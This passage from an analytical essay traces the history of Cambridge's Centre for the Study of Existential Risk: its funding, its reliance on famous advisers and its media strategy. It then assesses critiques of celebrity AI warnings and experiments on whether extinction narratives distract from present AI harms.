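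The best-known AI publication of that year was *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how criminals, states and others might use AI to cause harm and how to make this harder. Avin wrote it with Miles Brundage of FHI and researchers from several other organisations, so CSER deserves only part of the credit. In *Existential risk*, a summary of the centre's influence, the University of Cambridge describes the report as a product of "structured expert elicitation", a way of collecting expert judgements where data are scarce while guarding against bias. The university also credits CSER with changing international norms on publishing AI research, but it was describing its own centre and cited no outside assessment. CSER's researchers also worked on how to measure progress in AI and briefed the House of Lords on AI safety.

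In *Fundraising Success*, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes announced a five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust, a Cambridge charity. Together with other gifts, it would support CSER from 2019 to 2024. Catherine Rhodes, a specialist in biological risks, became executive director, and Ó hÉigeartaigh took charge of a joint AI programme with the Leverhulme centre. The Future of Life Institute later gave CSER $1 million. According to the institute's *University of Cambridge*, the money helped CSER to employ the historian Matthew Connelly as director from July 2023.

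CSER still studies biological, environmental and AI risks, and ways of managing extreme risks in general. Its AI work has included a project on the dangers of different kinds of AGI, which was funded by FLI according to CSER's *Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Some of its current work is very different from the subject of the launch. In April 2026 the University of Cambridge (2026) advertised a CSER post that involved gathering evidence and working with local authorities and other public bodies.

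### Whether the famous advisers brought the money

Musk's donation is the best evidence that a celebrity adviser brought CSER money, but it is weak evidence that his place on CSER's board did. He gave the money to FLI, which he also advised, after a conference that Tallinn had paid for. He would probably have given it even if he had never joined CSER, and CSER and FHI could still have entered the competition. CSER may have encouraged the donation by helping to organise the conference, but that work had little to do with publicity.

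Interest in AI risk was also growing for other reasons. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and when the University of Oxford announced the FLI grant, it linked FHI's expansion to the book's success. AI was improving quickly, and Hebden noted that by early 2015 the founders of the AI company DeepMind were among those voicing concern. Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority that March. Price told Hebden that the subject had become much more mainstream in two years, "partly thanks to CSER". That is plausible, but Price was not a neutral judge of his own centre's influence, which is hard to separate from the other changes happening at the same time.

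Hermann Hauser, a less famous adviser, may have given more directly. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes thanked the Hauser-Raspe Foundation, the charity of Hauser and his wife Pamela Raspe, but did not say how much it gave. Hauser made his career in Cambridge, so he might have supported the centre even if he had not been on its board.

FHI is a rough comparison. In April 2014 it had twelve staff and a budget of about £700,000 a year, more than 80 per cent of it from academic and industry funders, although it had rarely attracted as much press attention as CSER's launch. A university group could evidently raise substantial funding for this subject without that much publicity. But FHI had existed for nine years by then, and CSER might have grown more slowly without its advisers.

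The assessors' reports on the European, Templeton and Leverhulme bids would show whether the assessors gave any weight to the board, and Musk or his staff could say whether CSER had influenced his gift. Even with that evidence, it would be hard to separate the effect of Hawking's and Musk's fame from that of the reputations of Rees, Price and Cambridge, which the centre would have had anyway.

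## How insiders and critics judged the publicity

By the spring of 2015 Price believed that the plan to make CSER's subject respectable was working. He told Hebden that AI risk had become mainstream partly because of the centre, but he offered no measure of the change. He also had a reason to speak well of the centre, which was then trying to win several large grants.

FHI had hoped for something similar. In an August 2013 update to supporters, Ó hÉigeartaigh, who still worked there, said FHI considered establishing CSER so important because of the research itself, the "reputational boost" that a high-profile Cambridge centre would give the field, and the effect that "academic heavy-hitters like Rees and Price" could have on policy and public opinion. He also mentioned that Hawking had joined the board, but he expected the founders to be the ones who influenced policy and opinion. This was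 a forecast, and FHI had a stake in it too. It was bidding for European money jointly with CSER, and Ó hÉigeartaigh was about to become CSER's acting manager.

Brigitte Nerlich of the University of Nottingham, who had less to gain from the publicity, searched a news database for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". She found about 200 in British newspapers since 2007 (*Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, 2023). She concluded that CSER put existential risk "on the media map" in 2012, and that the centre and Rees dominated the discussion for some time. Musk's name appeared often only from 2015.

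However, her search was bound to favour CSER, because the centre's name contains the phrase she searched for. It would pick up an article that named the centre and mentioned AI, but miss one that warned about intelligent machines in other words. The sharpest rise in English-language coverage came later, from about 2017, and Nerlich thought advances in machine learning and growing ethical concerns had probably caused it. Her survey supports a narrower claim than Price's, namely that CSER helped make the term familiar to British newspaper readers.

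### Second thoughts about the press

Ó hÉigeartaigh became more cautious after he began dealing with reporters on CSER's behalf. After the Guardian's 2014 feature, he wrote on Less Wrong that the centre was considering whether to accept only media opportunities where its own people wrote the piece or could see and edit it before publication. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) had already cut back its dealings with the media, which he thought largely sensible. FHI still gave many interviews, with mixed results, but it had drawn up a list of "safe hands" journalists, and he said its publicity had become better and less erratic.

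Few newspapers let the people they write about edit an article, so the rule would have prevented most independent coverage. It also would not have given CSER full control. Even when Hawking, Russell and their colleagues wrote their own article for The Independent, the headline named only Hawking.

In his own talks to officials and people in industry, Ó hÉigeartaigh preferred to speak of "responsible innovation". He stressed the benefits of AI and synthetic biology, then compared research on extreme risks to an insurance policy against events everyone hopes will never happen. He found that British policymakers took his concerns more seriously if he first made clear that he favoured progress. He was wary of talk about "astronomical stakes", which could strike some listeners as grandiose, perhaps more so in Europe than in America. Rees also told Hebden that "responsible innovation" was the buzzword.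 He wanted the risks of AI and synthetic biology to become as mainstream as climate change, but with less negativity.

This was very different from the launch release, which had mentioned gorillas and humanity's last invention. That language had won the centre headlines, but a different style apparently worked better with the officials the centre wanted to influence.

On 7 June 2023 Ó hÉigeartaigh, posting as Sean_o_h, published *A note of caution about recent AI risk coverage* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Prominent AI scientists and company heads had just warned publicly of extinction, and political leaders were promising to act. He feared that these efforts "may have been too successful too soon". He thought AI capable of such harm was probably more than ten years away. If so, the warnings of 2023 might look silly by 2028, just as the real danger was approaching, and leaders who had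 risked their reputations once would be reluctant to do it again. He advised campaigners to admit that nobody knew the timing, and not to antagonise researchers who worked on AI's present harms.

The post does not draw on the CSER years and mentions neither the centre's launch nor its advisers, so it is not Ó hÉigeartaigh's verdict on 2012. Avin, one of CSER's first researchers, did comment on a draft. If anything, CSER's history counts mildly against Ó hÉigeartaigh's fear. More than ten years passed after the robot headlines without a catastrophe, yet Price observed that the subject had reached the White House and 10 Downing Street by 2023. One reader objected that AI would go on doing impressive things, so people would not dismiss the earlier warnings. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that this was a strong counter-argument.

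### Experts in other fields

Vassilis Galanos, a sociologist of technology, has made the most sustained criticism of the famous commentators. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) called them "expanding experts", people with undeniable expertise in one field who speak with authority about another. Galanos put their public warnings to the press between 2014 and 2018 in chronological order, then looked for the warnings' influence in EU, British and US policy documents. Galanos concluded that the warnings had affected policy while AI specialists were largely absent from the debate.

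*Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a later doctoral thesis by Galanos, discusses three main policy documents, all reports from October 2016, by a House of Commons committee, the European Parliament and the White House. All three called for close scrutiny of the ethical and legal questions that AI and robots raise, including the possibility of their escaping human control. According to Galanos, the reports were drafted with input from very few AI specialists, but showed the influence of prestigious commentators with little or no expertise in the subject, including Hawking, Musk, Bill Gates and Tegmark. Proposals for regulating AI and robotics that year often cited Hawking by name.

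CSER plays only a small part in this account. The chronology starts in 2014, more than a year after the launch and the first robot stories. In the abstract of the 2019 study, Galanos recommended research into the "purposes and origins" of new institutes for studying the future and its risks, without naming any. The thesis names CSER in a footnote about Bostrom's links with four such institutes.

The criticism still applies to the method CSER chose. Price wanted reputation to carry over from one field to another. Galanos objects to that transfer because it gives influence to people who may not understand the technology. The law professor Ryan Calo, who hosted the first White House workshop on AI policy, made the same complaint in a 2017 essay. As quoted in Slashdot's *Why AI Won't Take Over The Earth*, he wrote that claims of an AI apocalypse came almost entirely from people such as Musk,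 Hawking and Bostrom, who "possess no formal training in the field".

Galanos's case is weakest on the claimed effect on policy. A chronology can show that the warnings came before the reports, but not that the reports would have been different without them. Other scholars who compared the three reports thought governments had probably written them independently in response to the general resurgence of AI. Galanos suspected some hidden common cause. One obvious candidate is progress in the technology itself, as DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol that March. The thesis also presents the famous warnings as following Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but Hawking and his co-authors published their article a few months before the book.

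The famous commentators may not have pushed the specialists aside. For the thesis, Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain, mostly between 2017 and 2019. They acknowledged that specialists had little part in policymaking but showed little desire to change that. Many worried that hype would lead the public to expect or fear too much, yet admitted that they also made exaggerated promises to win funding. Galanos also notes that policymakers began consulting more experts in about 2018.

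CSER could also reply that some of its board members were AI specialists. Besides Russell, they included Murray Shanahan, an AI and robotics researcher at Imperial College London who later led the Leverhulme centre's branch there. The charge of expanding expertise fits Hawking and Musk, but not Russell or Shanahan. It is therefore a stronger criticism of newspapers that ignored the specialists than of the centre that had recruited them, although CSER knew that Hawking's and Musk's names would attract reporters.

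### What AI researchers thought

Russell's support did not win over his colleagues. Many researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, saw him as a specialist in older methods. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who had led the recent advances, at first played down the danger. Andrew Ng, another prominent researcher, compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Besides reacting to celebrities, critics dismissed Bostrom's book as philosophy, and many thought that machines powerful enough to pose the danger were too far off to plan for. By about 2016 open mockery had become less common, and Bengio accepted that a few people should probably work on the problem.

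People who took the risk seriously noticed that the famous names were a distraction, and tried to direct attention to the specialists. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) began with the stir over Musk, Hawking and Bostrom's book, then turned to a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists. The scientists strongly expected that machines would sometime this century be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, but thought the timing very hard to predict.

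The following May, Krakovna (2015) complained in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* that the media focused "relentlessly" on Musk, Hawking and Gates. She recommended the blogger Scott Alexander's review of leading AI researchers' views, which included only respected industry scientists and professors with many highly cited papers. Such a list can show that some eminent specialists shared the concern, but not how many did.

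Specialists drew less press attention when they appeared beside the celebrities. In January 2015 dozens of scientists and other experts signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". ITPro headlined its article *Stephen Hawking signs open letter against AI "pitfalls"* and named Musk in the line below.

Several leading researchers have since come to share the view that Hawking popularised. In May 2023 Hinton said he had left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. Later that month the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Many AI scientists signed it, as did Rees, whom the organisers listed under "Other Notable Figures". Five days after the statement came out, The Independent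 reported Rees's view that AI was a threat on the scale of a pandemic but "won't herald the death of humanity".

These later warnings weaken the argument that only outsiders fear AI, but they do not make Hawking an AI expert, and the field has not reached a consensus. In autumn 2025, Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* described a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers and concluded that on the whole they were not concerned.

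The disagreement may be about more than expertise. In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos repeated the charge against Hawking and Musk, then examined Hinton's warnings as another move in a contest over who defines AI. Hinton clearly has technical knowledge, so if his warnings are open to the same kind of analysis, adding more computer scientists to CSER's board would not have fully answered this criticism.

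### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other concerns

Other critics object to the message itself, arguing that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. A 2023 editorial in Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price replied that people should take even a small chance of a very large disaster seriously. His argument supports studying the risk, but it does not show that the coverage leaves enough room for other concerns.

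Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set the objection out step by step. In their version, talk of existential risk is supposed to have four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate debates about policy while they argue for self-regulation.
- It helps AI companies to turn public discussion towards future risks.
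- It leads politicians to concentrate on possible future systems when they propose laws.

If these effects distract from addressing present harms, then so does the talk that produces them. The weak point in this argument is the claim that the talk produces the effects. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that fear of extinction was responsible. They thought a simpler explanation was that ChatGPT had both attracted investors and alarmed the public. Swoboda's co-author Uuk is not neutral, since he works for FLI, which campaigns on these risks and has funded CSER, but critics still need evidence for their causal claim.

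A related complaint is that some people who warn about AI also profit from it. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru has called talk of existential threats a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Musk is an obvious target. Nerlich noted that he helped to launch OpenAI in 2015 because he was worried about AI, and found it ironic that the company's chatbot later prompted the loudest warnings yet. She did not connect this with his place on CSER's board. A centre that relies on someone's reputation can be harmed by what that person does later, but no critic seems to have shown that Musk's later career harmed CSER.

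The best experimental evidence on distraction comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. Participants in the first and third were American, and the second was split equally between Americans and Britons. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone.

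The table shows how the catastrophic headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. Capability is on a five-point scale and the other two ratings are on ten-point scales. "Significant" means the effect remained statistically significant after a correction for the large number of tests.

| What participants rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
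| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28, significant | Not measured | +0.25, significant |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | +0.18, significant | Not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without consistently making them less worried about present harms. The only sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and was not reproduced in the third. In every group of the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

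This is good evidence about how readers respond, but it cannot show what happened to CSER. The participants had seen more than a year of news about ChatGPT, whereas most readers in 2012 were probably meeting the subject for the first time. The headlines they read were sober and made no reference to the Terminator. They could also rate every risk highly without having to choose between them, whereas an editor has limited space and a funder has limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, similarly says that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

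Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who include campaign staff, have almost the opposite worry. They argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect the danger with their own lives. They say people are moved more by job losses and damage to relationships or mental health. If this is right, the robot stories may have made CSER widely known without making many readers care about its work. But the founders mainly wanted to win over scholars and policymakers, which did not require a mass movement.

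The distraction most relevant to CSER was that AI took space from the centre's other subjects in the same few paragraphs of coverage. Grossman complained that reporters were ignoring synthetic biology in favour of killer robots. There was less concern about AI's present harms to displace in 2012, when few people were campaigning about biased algorithms. Hoes and Gilardi did not test whether one extreme risk crowds out another.
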